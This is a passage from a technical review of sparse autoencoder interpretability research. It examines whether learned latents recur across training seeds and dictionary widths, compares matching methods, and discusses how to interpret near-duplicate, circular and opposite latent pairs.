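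In their model of a split, the parent's weight divides among its children according to their energy. If the letters, digits and ASCII latents carry 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the base64 latent's energy, they receive those shares of its weight. In absorption, if a specific latent absorbs 36 per cent of the general latent's energy, 64 per cent of the general latent's weight goes to its reduced counterpart and 36 per cent to the absorbing latent, which also receives all the weight of the original specific latent. From the decoder directions alone, a researcher might find one match for the split and two for absorption, or none, depending on the angles.

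These exact shares hold when the comparison includes only the latents in question. In a full dictionary, thousands of other latents can receive part of the same weight. The proofs also do not cover composed latents.

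## Different seeds: finding the same latent again

Two SAEs of different widths have different numbers of latents, so some mismatch between them is expected. When only the seed differs, the model, data and SAE design are the same, so both runs should learn the same latents if training recovers a fixed set of features. To check this, a researcher has to work out which latent in one run corresponds to which in the other.

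### One partner or several

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, because shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way renumbers the latents without changing the output. Latent 500 in one run therefore has no relation to latent 500 in another, and researchers have to pair latents by similarity. Nearest-neighbour matching can match several latents to the same partner, while the Hungarian algorithm produces one-to-one pairs.

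The two methods disagree when one run has split a latent. Suppose that two runs have three latents each. Run A has one for base64, one for HTTP requests and one for Arabic script. Run B has also learned Arabic, but it has split base64 into letters and digits and has nothing for HTTP. The decoder cosines in this invented example are:

| | B: base64 letters | B: base64 digits | B: Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
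| A: base64 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| A: HTTP | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A: Arabic | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A nearest-neighbour search from run B finds a partner with cosine above 0.7 for all three latents, because letters and digits both match A's base64 latent. A search from run A finds partners for only two, because nothing in B resembles HTTP. One-to-one matching pairs base64 with letters, Arabic with Arabic, and HTTP with digits (at 0.10), for a total of 1.95. Pairing base64 with digits and HTTP with letters instead would total only 1.80. Two of the three latents in each run now have a partner above 0.7, but the digits latent seems to have no counterpart in run A, even though its cosine with A's base64 latent is 0.80.

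The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching matters less in real SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* applies both methods to SAEs for GPT-2 small with 16,384 latents. Of the latents matched by at least one method, 97.8 per cent are matched by both. Any latent with a one-to-one partner above the threshold must also have a nearest neighbour above it, so one-to-one matching loses only about 2 per cent of the nearest-neighbour matches. Two latents in one run seldom have the same close match in another. This doesn't show that splitting is rare, because neither method would match splits whose children have cosines below 0.7 with the parent.

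One-to-one matching is also slow, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, needed eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to match two dictionaries of 131,000 latents.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia 160M. Every run saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They computed one Hungarian matching from the decoder directions and another from the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. According to an earlier EleutherAI post on the same experiment, the reason for this threshold is that it excludes over 99 per cent of the latents for which the two matchings disagree.

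The matched cosines fell into a high group and a low group, and 42 per cent of latents were shared (the earlier post gave 53 per cent). For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30 per cent were shared. These percentages are lower than a decoder-only test would give, because the match must hold in the encoder too.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs, about 35 per cent of the latents in one run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of recurring in each new run, independently of the others, only about 1 per cent ($0.58^8$) would have remained unmatched. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve that levels off above zero fits the decline much better than one that falls to zero, so some latents might never have a counterpart,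 however many runs are added.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures these differences one latent at a time across 96 seeds, counting a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were "stable", reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5 per cent. SAEs of the same kind trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had a far smaller share of stable latents, so recurrence depends on structure that the language model learned, not only on SAE training.

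### What changes the overlap

SAEs trained from different seeds have a smaller share of latents in common when their dictionaries are wider. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs from two seeds on Google's Gemini embedding model and matched their decoder directions one-to-one. They found partners for 91.8 per cent of latents at a width of 512, 87.0 per cent at 4,096 and 54.5 per cent at 32,768. The widest SAEs also had 64 active latents per input instead of 32, which may account for part of the drop. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3 per cent over five seeds for an SAE with only 15 latents.

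Latents that recur across seeds may still have no match in a dictionary of a different width. Of the 512 latents in the smallest Gemini dictionary, only 59.2 per cent had a match in every larger dictionary, and the figure for a second seed was 57.2 per cent. Many of the latents that recur across seeds at width 512 must therefore be missing from at least one wider dictionary.

Allowing more active latents also lowers the overlap. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3 to 11.8 per cent. Longer training raises the overlap, up to a point. The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off near 8 per cent at 10 billion tokens. In very short runs, according to *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the decoder similarity between seeds is still within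 1.5 per cent of the value for random dictionaries.

Latents that fire often are easier to find again. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) matched the latents of two TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of their position paper. The rarest latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners. The average was 0.84 for latents that fired between 54 and 1,200 times, and 0.96 for the few that fired more than 26,700 times. But frequency isn't the whole explanation, since Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that fire more often than latents shared by all nine runs.

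### What an unmatched latent means

Some unmatched latents have clear meanings, so they aren't all noise. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's first run fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model could tell which texts activate the latent with 86.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The latent's assigned partner in the other run fires on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.10. The closest of 32,768 random directions in this space would typically have a higher cosine similarity, about 0.15, so the one-to-one matching merely assigned the latent a leftover partner.

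This example isn't typical, because Paulo and Belrose chose it for having a description that scored well while its partner's scored badly. On average, latents that recur in more runs have better descriptions. A good description is only weak evidence that a latent captures something the model uses, because the SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 could also score well on the same kind of test.

In the trained GPT-2, automatic descriptions mention a "substring" for 38.9 per cent of unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of stable ones, and a "phrase" for 4.1 per cent of unstable latents and 32.0 per cent of stable ones. The unstable latents also contribute less to next-token prediction. The researchers deleted random groups of latents from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Deleting stable latents did far more damage to its predictions, even though the researchers deleted four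 unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the unstable latents' weaker activity.

A latent can also lack a partner because two runs describe the same region of activation space with different axes. Suppose that one run has three latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another has latents along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

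The vectors in each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same space, yet no cosine between the sets exceeds 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7, no latent from one run would match a latent from the other.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* proposes this explanation for much of the disagreement, and tests it on synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 features that all lie in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but a latent for a feature in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also account well for the unstable latents of other runs. But the subspace they share has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with roughly 620 for stable latents, so ambiguity within a few small planes can't explain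 all of the disagreement.

Runs also disagree when the SAE has the wrong number of latents. In another synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 features. The best 80 latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but the average between matched latents from different runs, over all 160, was only 0.77. The spare latents were mostly near-copies of features the SAE had already learned, and different runs copied different ones. This lowers the average under one-to-one matching, because if one run has three copies of a feature and another has only two, the third copy must be matched with something else. With 80 latents for 800 features, both averages were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60, since no run could learn all the features.

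### Is absorption to blame?

Absorption could also make runs differ. If several ways of absorbing a general feature give a similar loss, different seeds might lead to different ones. In its post, EleutherAI interpreted the frequently firing unmatched latents as evidence of splitting or absorption. In the later paper, Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is not the main cause.

Paulo and Belrose argue that if absorption were driving the disagreement between seeds, overlap would fall as absorption became more common. Instead, overlap rises with fewer active latents and with longer training, even though absorption becomes more common in both cases. Only the effect of width matches the prediction, since wider dictionaries have more absorption and less overlap. Paulo and Belrose also found no absorption in their SAEs, but they note that the usual measure was designed for the residual stream,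 the running total that a transformer's layers add to, and may not work on the feedforward outputs they studied.

The trends are good evidence that something else causes most of the disagreement, but they don't show that shared latents are free of absorption. In the four-feature toy model from earlier, one run might absorb the general feature completely while another keeps the two features separate. The general latents from the two runs would then have a decoder cosine of 1 and an encoder cosine of 0.71, and the specific latents would have a decoder cosine of 0.71 and an encoder cosine of 1. All four cosines pass 0.7, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would count both latents as shared, even though one run's general latent doesn't fire when the specific feature is present. If both runs absorbed the feature in the same way, all four cosines would be 1.

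### Runs that start from the same place

A comparison between seeds is informative only if the runs start from different weights. The public Gemma Scope SAEs don't meet this condition, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for all of them. Another group matched latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 with the Hungarian algorithm and found good agreement, which Paulo and Belrose think probably depends on the shared seed. The shared seed may also have affected Leask and colleagues' comparison of two Gemma Scope dictionaries of different widths, although it need not give matrices of different sizes the same starting directions.

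*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows how large the effect of a shared initialization can be. It examines archetypal SAEs, which keep each decoder direction close to a weighted average of representative data points. Earlier work had reported that these SAEs were unusually stable, but every run in that work started from the same decoder, so the distance between runs was zero before training began. The table gives the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between matched latents of two SAEs for Pythia 160M.

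| SAE and starting decoder | Distance after training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.112 |

The shared start alone produced more agreement between runs than the archetypal design did. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts, the average nearest-neighbour distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while the distance for ordinary TopK SAEs fell to 0.17. They recommend plotting this distance throughout training, because only runs that start far apart and move together show that the data determine the result.

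They also point out that cosines can be high because activations have a large mean. Cluster centres from Pythia's raw activations had an average pairwise cosine of 0.36, which dropped to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean. Decoder directions that stay close to the raw data would show the same false similarity.

Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and the 96-seed study all varied the starting weights but kept the order of the training data fixed, so their figures don't measure how well two runs would agree if the data order changed as well.

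### Consistency as a target

Paulo and Belrose conclude from their results that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that researchers shouldn't treat its latents as a complete list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is much more useful to science if its parts are demonstrably stable. They accept that perfect agreement between runs is unrealistic and that a single run is good enough for exploration. For claims about causes or safety, though, they want researchers to measure consistency and report it alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

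Song and colleagues measure the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing of latents, which they call the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for Pythia 160M reached about 0.80. A pair's cosine also tracks similarity in meaning to some extent. When a language model rated the similarity of the two latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, the average was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

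The score of 0.80 and the 42 per cent of latents shared conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The score is an average cosine, so a pair with a cosine of 0.6 still counts as 0.6. The 42 per cent is the share of latents that pass a strict test on both encoder and decoder. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as wide, trained them on different activations, and selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

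The studies do conflict on whether TopK SAEs are more consistent than standard SAEs with an L1 penalty. Song and colleagues found that they are, whereas Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent. The 96-seed study's results for GPT-2 agree with Paulo and Belrose.

| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
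| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Brzozowski and Chung relay a suggestion from Paulo and Belrose that different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the conflict. A latent that never fires gets little training, so its direction stays nearly random and lowers any average similarity that includes it. Song and colleagues found that their L1 SAE had many rarely firing latents with low similarity, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

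Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for TopK. They assume that every input is an exact combination of $k$ dictionary directions, that the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, and that encoding any combination of $k$ latents' outputs gives back the original activations. With sufficiently varied data, any two SAEs that meet these conditions must have the same directions, apart from their order, scale and sign. For $m$ latents, the theorem requires $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ suitable examples, which is already 940,800 for 16 latents and $k = 3$. Song and colleagues therefore treat consistency on real activations as an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

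In a synthetic test of that size, with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true features and standard SAEs had 0.63. By a rough calculation, two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAEs did little better than chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M, the random score would be well below 0.2, so the 0.80 there reflects real agreement.

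Consistency can be a poor target on its own. In the GPT-2 experiments, the lowest value of $k$ gave the most stable TopK dictionary but the worst reconstruction. The toy models showed that too low an L0 makes latents mix features. Song and colleagues say that consistency does not establish faithfulness to the model. They also warn that it favours common patterns, so researchers might overlook latents for minority groups or languages with little training data because those latents recur less often.

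### Letting one latent correspond to several

Both kinds of matching test whether a latent has a partner, while the transport method of Suvorikova and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, measures how much of a latent's activity corresponds to each latent in the other run. Moving one unit of weight between latents with co-activation $\rho$ adds $2(1-\rho)$ to the total that the method minimizes, and a small penalty favors spreading the weight out. Each latent's total weight must equal its share of its dictionary's energy. In the three-latent example, A's base64 latent could send weight to both letters and digits, so both children could have a counterpart.

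The experiments use activations throughout, and the angle between decoder directions doesn't affect the cost. The results are therefore evidence about correspondence between seeds, but don't test decoder cosine similarity.

The clearest example comes from five TopK SAEs, each with 64 latents, for a tiny language model trained on children's stories. Two latents from different runs both fire most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight goes to the second, but this is only 54.76 per cent of the weight the second receives, and the rest comes from other latents. These percentages imply that the second latent's share of its dictionary's energy is about 1.8 times the first's. Ordinary matching could pair the two latents but would miss this imbalance. A split could produce such a pattern, but Suvorikova and colleagues caution that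 the fractions alone aren't enough to show that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model's output.

The fractions also depend on the text. The average transport cost between the five SAEs was 2.6 per cent higher on stories about families than on stories about animals, and it was higher for all ten pairs of SAEs. Decoder cosines can't show this difference because they are computed from the weights alone. But the effect may be specific to that model. With ten seeds for each of three larger models, the confidence intervals for the difference included zero.

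In those larger models (GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and a bigger story model), Suvorikova and colleagues also measured which latents account for the disagreement between seeds. They ranked the latents by energy and divided them into groups that carried about 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the total. Across six combinations of model and width, the weakest group accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the transport cost, and the strongest for 16 to 29 per cent. Per unit of energy, the weakest group therefore contributed at least 4.8 times as much disagreement as the strongest. This agrees with the decoder results for rarely firing latents, although a latent can also have low energy because it fires often but weakly.

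## Single dictionaries: near-duplicates and false alarms

Most people who use an SAE download a single dictionary and have no second seed or width to compare it with, but they can still search it for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, chance won't produce a cosine of 0.7, so any pair that similar has some other cause. The two latents may be duplicates, siblings from a split, or latents for different things that the model represents in similar directions.

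### How common close pairs are

Zhang and Wang searched more than 600 SAEs of seven designs, with widths from about 4,000 to 131,000. They call a pair redundant if its decoder cosine is at least 0.7. "Close" is a safer word, since redundancy is what the test is supposed to establish. The simplest measure is the share of all pairs that are close, for a threshold $\theta$ and a dictionary of width $m$:

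$$\text{RedundancyRate}_\theta = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\big[\cos(d_i,d_j)\geq\theta\big]$$

This measure gives every pair the same weight, although a researcher will meet some latents far more often than others. Zhang and Wang therefore rank latents by mean dominance, which is the average share of an input's total activation that a latent supplies:

$$\bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}\right]$$

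One variant computes the redundancy rate for the $n$ most dominant latents only. Another divides the dictionary into quartiles by dominance and asks whether a quartile has more than its share of close pairs. Each pair has two endpoints, and the enrichment of quartile $q$ is

$$E_q = \frac{\text{share of close-pair endpoints in } q}{\text{share of active latents in } q}$$

If the top quartile holds 25 per cent of the active latents and 40 per cent of the endpoints, its enrichment is 1.6, meaning its latents have on average 1.6 times as many close partners as active latents overall.

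The median enrichment of the top quartile was 1.64 (95 per cent interval 1.51 to 1.74), and it was above 1 in 71.5 per cent of the SAEs. The choice of threshold doesn't explain this, because when only pairs within the same quartile were counted, the top quartile had the most close pairs in 72 to 83 per cent of SAEs at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9.

Close pairs are uncommon in most of the dictionary. Depending on the design, between 0.2 and 3.8 per cent of latents in the top quartile belonged to a close pair, and between 0.01 and 2.8 per cent in the bottom quartile. But close pairs are the norm among the few most dominant latents, as the table shows. Three of the designs have not been mentioned before: Gated SAEs determine separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, PAnneal SAEs change the form of the sparsity penalty during training, and Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries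 inside larger ones.

| Design | Top 10 latents with a close partner | Top 100 latents with a close partner | Close pairs that include a silent latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 93.3% | 71.4% | 38.9% |
| JumpReLU | 81.9% | 29.2% | 51.7% |
| TopK | 68.8% | 20.9% | 21.5% |
| BatchTopK | 65.7% | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| PAnneal | 63.6% | 16.9% | 35.9% |
| Gated | 53.6% | 25.6% | 0.1% |
| Matryoshka | 33.6% | 3.6% | 31.1% |

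These figures are a poor basis for ranking the designs. Median L0 ranged from about 50 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka to 1,383 for Gated, so the differences could come from sparsity as much as from design.

The last column shows a kind of false alarm. Many close pairs include a latent that never fired in the test sample, and Zhang and Wang exclude these from their main analysis. They suggest that such latents stayed near their random starting directions and matched by accident. But if those directions were independent and uniformly random, a match this close would be practically impossible, because in 768 dimensions a cosine of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from zero. Something in the initialization or the training must have given the silent latents similar directions. The exclusion would also remove most duplicates among rare latents, because the sample had only about 12,000 tokens. A latent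 that fires once in 100,000 tokens had an almost 90 per cent chance of never firing in it.

The raw counts of close pairs make the effect of width hard to judge. In standard ReLU SAEs for a one-layer model trained on children's stories, the number of close pairs within the top quartile rose from 101,376 at a width of 4,096 to 545,472 at 16,384 and 1,328,227 at 65,536. But the reported number of pairs per latent implies that each count pools three SAEs and includes at most 3,000 latents per quartile from each. If so, 6.5, 4.0 and 9.8 per cent of the possible pairs were close. The same calculation for GPT-2 small gives 0.6, 0.4 and 1.4 per cent. In both models, the share of close pairs is highest in the widest dictionaries but lower at the middle width than at the narrowest.

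Zhang and Wang found much less redundancy among dominant latents in SAEs for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, and suggest that the size of the language model matters. But Pythia 160M is only slightly larger than GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, so differences between the SAEs are a likelier explanation. Zhang and Wang trained the GPT-2 and children's-story SAEs themselves, on the output of a feedforward layer and with only 73.7 million tokens, less than a hundredth of what Paulo and Belrose used. Some of the close pairs in these SAEs might have separated or disappeared with longer training. The Pythia and Gemma SAEs came from a public collection and were trained on the residual stream.

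Whether spare latents become duplicates appears to depend on the data and the training set-up. Zhang and Wang also trained 105 SAEs on synthetic data with 128 known concepts, at widths of 256 to 1,024, so every SAE had at least twice as many latents as concepts. Among 18.6 million pairs of active latents, only 81 had a cosine of 0.7 or more. Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that spare latents in their synthetic SAEs mostly became near-copies.

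### Close partners that fire at different times

Zhang and Wang checked whether decoder cosine reflects meaning by having a language model describe latents from 136 SAEs and comparing the descriptions of 95,206 pairs. Pairs with higher decoder cosines tended to have more similar descriptions (rank correlation 0.42), and the correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs. This is reasonable evidence that close latents have related meanings, but not that they have the same meaning, since latents for Monday and Tuesday would also get similar descriptions.

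Close pairs in the top quartile had an average encoder cosine of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for close pairs in the rest of the dictionary. The most dominant latents have more close partners than the rest, but these pairs look less like duplicates because the two latents probably activate on different inputs.

In the extreme case, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, several latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. Geometrically, this is feature splitting in which each child adds little to the shared direction. Their example comes from a TopK SAE for Pythia 160M with 65,536 latents. One latent fires on "the", and another on possessives such as "his", "her" and "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74 and their encoder cosine is 0.21. In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times.

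To test whether the two directions have the same effect, Zhang and Wang added each in turn to the model's activation at the end of short prompts such as "The committee's primary". In the 18 prompts where neither latent was already active, the first direction raised the score of the next token "aim" by 0.56 on average and the second by 0.61. The average rise was 0.47 greater than for unrelated directions from latents that fire about equally often. The two latents seem to push the model towards similar continuations, but the evidence covers only one token, which the researchers chose after exploring the pair's effects. If the latents are siblings whose separate parts are perpendicular, a cosine of 0.74 makes each separate part 0.59 times as large as the shared part, so the latents could still affect other tokens quite differently.

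Pairs like this are a small minority. Zhang and Wang looked for pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, an encoder cosine of at most 0.4 and almost no overlap in firing. Between 2.6 and 3.8 per cent of close pairs qualified, depending on the SAE's L0.

### Should the test compare encoders instead?

Zhang and Wang's case for decoders is partly geometric. A model's activations cluster around a mean direction, so an encoder pointing along it would fire on nearly every input. Sparsity should therefore force encoders away from that direction, whatever the latents represent. In the SAEs Zhang and Wang measured, the median angle between encoders and the mean direction was 88 to 93 degrees.

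This is weaker support than it seems, because almost any direction would pass the same test. A random direction in 768 dimensions is typically within about 2 degrees of perpendicular to any fixed one. Decoders were just as far from the mean, at 90 to 94 degrees, even though they don't determine when a latent fires. The angle between each latent's own encoder and decoder is better evidence. Its median was 24 to 50 degrees, depending on the collection of SAEs. The two vectors clearly have different functions, so testing one can't replace testing the other.

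Zhang and Wang also make a stronger claim, that checking decoders is enough. They argue that two latents with different decoders cannot have identical encoders in an optimal SAE. This argument holds for an L1 penalty. For example, if the decoders are perpendicular, merging the two latents cuts the penalty by 29 per cent without changing the output. But trained SAEs are not optimal, so they may still contain such pairs.

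The rarely firing latents in Neel Nanda's 2023 replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, are an exception. They share an encoder direction but not a decoder direction. They made up about 60 per cent of the SAE's 16,384 latents, and 97.5 per cent of them had encoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average. On one input, 95 per cent of the group, or more than 9,000 latents, fired at once.

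A second seed produced nearly the same shared encoder direction, with a cosine of 0.96 between the two averages. When Nanda trained another SAE and kept its weights perpendicular to that direction, a new group of rare latents formed around a different direction. Nanda could not work out what the original direction meant.

A reader's comment on the post plausibly suggests that these latents are dying. The L1 penalty pushes a useless latent to fire as rarely as possible. If one encoder direction minimises firing, all useless latents will drift towards it. Nothing pushes their decoders to align, and because a latent's weights change only when it fires, the drift slows down before it finishes. Removing the group lowered the share of the layer's effect on the model's loss that the SAE recovered only from 92 to 91 per cent, which fits this explanation.

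If the explanation is right, the group contains no duplicates in the usual sense, because its latents don't stand for any feature. They still take up more than half of the dictionary, so its width would be a badly misleading count of features. Zhang and Wang's survey could not have revealed such a group, because its decoder test would not flag these latents and its activity filter would remove most of them. Comparing encoders as well takes one more matrix product.

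### Neighbours on a circle

The false alarms so far involve latents that do little. A more serious kind involves latents that work properly but represent different values of the same variable. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension, and used decoder cosine to find them:

1. Compute the cosine of every pair of decoder directions, link the pairs above a threshold, and treat each connected group as a cluster. (They also used spectral clustering, another way to divide up such a graph.)
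2. For each cluster, rebuild the model's activations from that cluster's latents alone.
3. Plot the result along its main directions of variation and look for shapes.

In one GPT-2 small cluster, the days of the week lie in order around a circle. Two other clusters show the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters on how hard they are to break into independent or mutually exclusive parts, and the day, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Clusters for days and months also appeared in Mistral 7B.

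Because activations can't be negative, two latents can reach only the wedge between their directions, so covering a full circle takes at least three. With so few, several must fire on most inputs. Adding latents lets each one cover a short arc on its own. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* shows this with SAEs of 4, 8 and 24 latents on a toy circle, where the loss falls slightly as more latents "tile" the circle, each firing on a smaller part of it.

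This has a direct effect on the cosine test. If $K$ latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of $\cos(360°/K)$. That is 0 for 4 latents, 0.71 for 8 and 0.97 for 24, so a wide enough dictionary will always trigger the alarm. Twelve months would give 0.87 and seven weekdays 0.62. Real clusters look more like cones than flat circles, according to Engels and colleagues, because the latents also share an "intensity" direction. If that shared part has length $h$ relative to the circle's radius, the cosine between neighbours becomes

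$$\frac{h^2+\cos(360°/K)}{h^2+1}$$

With $h = 1$, the cosine is 0.81 between neighbouring weekdays and 0.05 between days three apart, so the test would flag Monday with Tuesday but not with Thursday.

Merging the latents for Monday and Tuesday would destroy information that some models use. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the day's representation to another day's point on the circle that represents the days of the week, and replaced the rest of the activation at that token with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. A circle taken from the SAE cluster in Mistral worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations.

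Nobody knows how many close pairs have this cause. Engels and colleagues found few other shapes they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by their method.

The weekday "circle" may also be less continuous than it looks. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports that in natural text, activations for a single weekday scatter with a radius 0.65 times that of the ring, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart. The text does not systematically fill the gaps between days. This makes little difference to the cosine test, because neighbouring latents are close and mean different things whether they tile a curve or mark seven separate points.

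Decoder cosine can also fail to group latents that belong together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took the three latents that best represented each of colour, weekday and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to recover the three groups from pairwise similarity. Neither decoder cosine nor the correlation between activation strengths separated the groups, but measuring how often one latent fires when the other does worked well. The result involves only nine latents, but it is unsurprising because three latents evenly spaced around a circle have pairwise cosines of -0.5. Engels and colleagues could find the circles because each cluster had enough latents in between to form a chain of pairs with high cosine similarity.

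### Opposite pairs

A search for high cosines also misses the pairs of opposite latents that Dorrell's theory explains. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Many of these dense latents form such pairs, with nearly opposite encoders as well as decoders.

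Sun and colleagues measure the pattern with an antipodality score. Write $w_i$ for the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $d_i$ for its decoder direction:

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(w_i,w_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

If the encoder cosine is -0.95 and the decoder cosine is -0.97, their product is 0.92. Most latents that fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. The score rose with firing frequency in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, for both GPT-2 and Gemma.

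Two cosines of +0.95 and +0.97 would also give 0.92, so opposites and duplicates can get the same score, and only the signs distinguish them. Sun and colleagues checked the signs and report no nearly identical pairs. This is consistent with Zhang and Wang, who found close partners for most of the top ten latents, because a typical close pair in their top quartile has an encoder cosine of about 0.4. Even with a decoder cosine of 0.8, its product would be only about 0.3.

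Opposite latents describe a single line, so a count of latents includes one model direction twice, but they are not otherwise redundant because each covers the half of the line that the other can't. In one pair from layer 25 of Gemma, the combined activation closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. Deleting one latent would leave the SAE unable to represent this uncertainty on one side of its baseline.

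Dense latents also seem to reflect something in the model. Sun and colleagues removed the directions that the dense latents span from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned far fewer dense latents than an SAE trained after they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents.

Searching separately for the lowest cosines is better than using absolute values, which would mix opposite pairs with close ones that need different treatment.

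### Sorting close pairs by when they fire

After a search produces a list of close pairs, the next step is to run the model on text and record the set $S_i$ of positions where each latent $i$ fires. Two measures describe how much a pair's firings overlap. Containment, $|S_i\cap S_j|/|S_i|$, is the share of latent $i$'s firings where $j$ also fires, and it can differ when $i$ and $j$ are swapped. Jaccard overlap, $|S_i\cap S_j|/|S_i\cup S_j|$, is, of the positions where at least one latent fires, the share where both do.

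Zhang and Wang used these to sort pairs into four patterns. They compared pairs whose decoder cosine was at least 0.7 to pairs from the same SAEs whose cosine was below 0.3, matched for how often the latents fire. They included only latents that fired at least 20 times.

| Pattern | Rule | Cosine at least 0.7 | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-like | both containments at least 0.8 | 27.4% | 2.1% |
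| Nested | larger containment at least 0.8, smaller at most 0.6 | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Separate | Jaccard at most 0.1, both containments at most 0.2 | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| Partial overlap | everything else | 34.9% | 16.7% |

The decoder test is informative, because close pairs are 13 times as likely as distant ones to be duplicate-like. But only about a quarter of close pairs are duplicate-like, so merging every pair above 0.7 would mostly combine latents that fire on noticeably different inputs.

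Pairs that look like duplicates still need a further check, because the rule ignores how strongly the latents fire. Two latents could fire at the same positions but with one growing stronger as the other weakens, acting as two coordinates of one two-dimensional feature. Co-activation similarity, which takes activation strength into account, would be lower for such a pair than for true duplicates. If both co-activation similarity and decoder cosine are close to 1, merging the pair will barely change the reconstruction.

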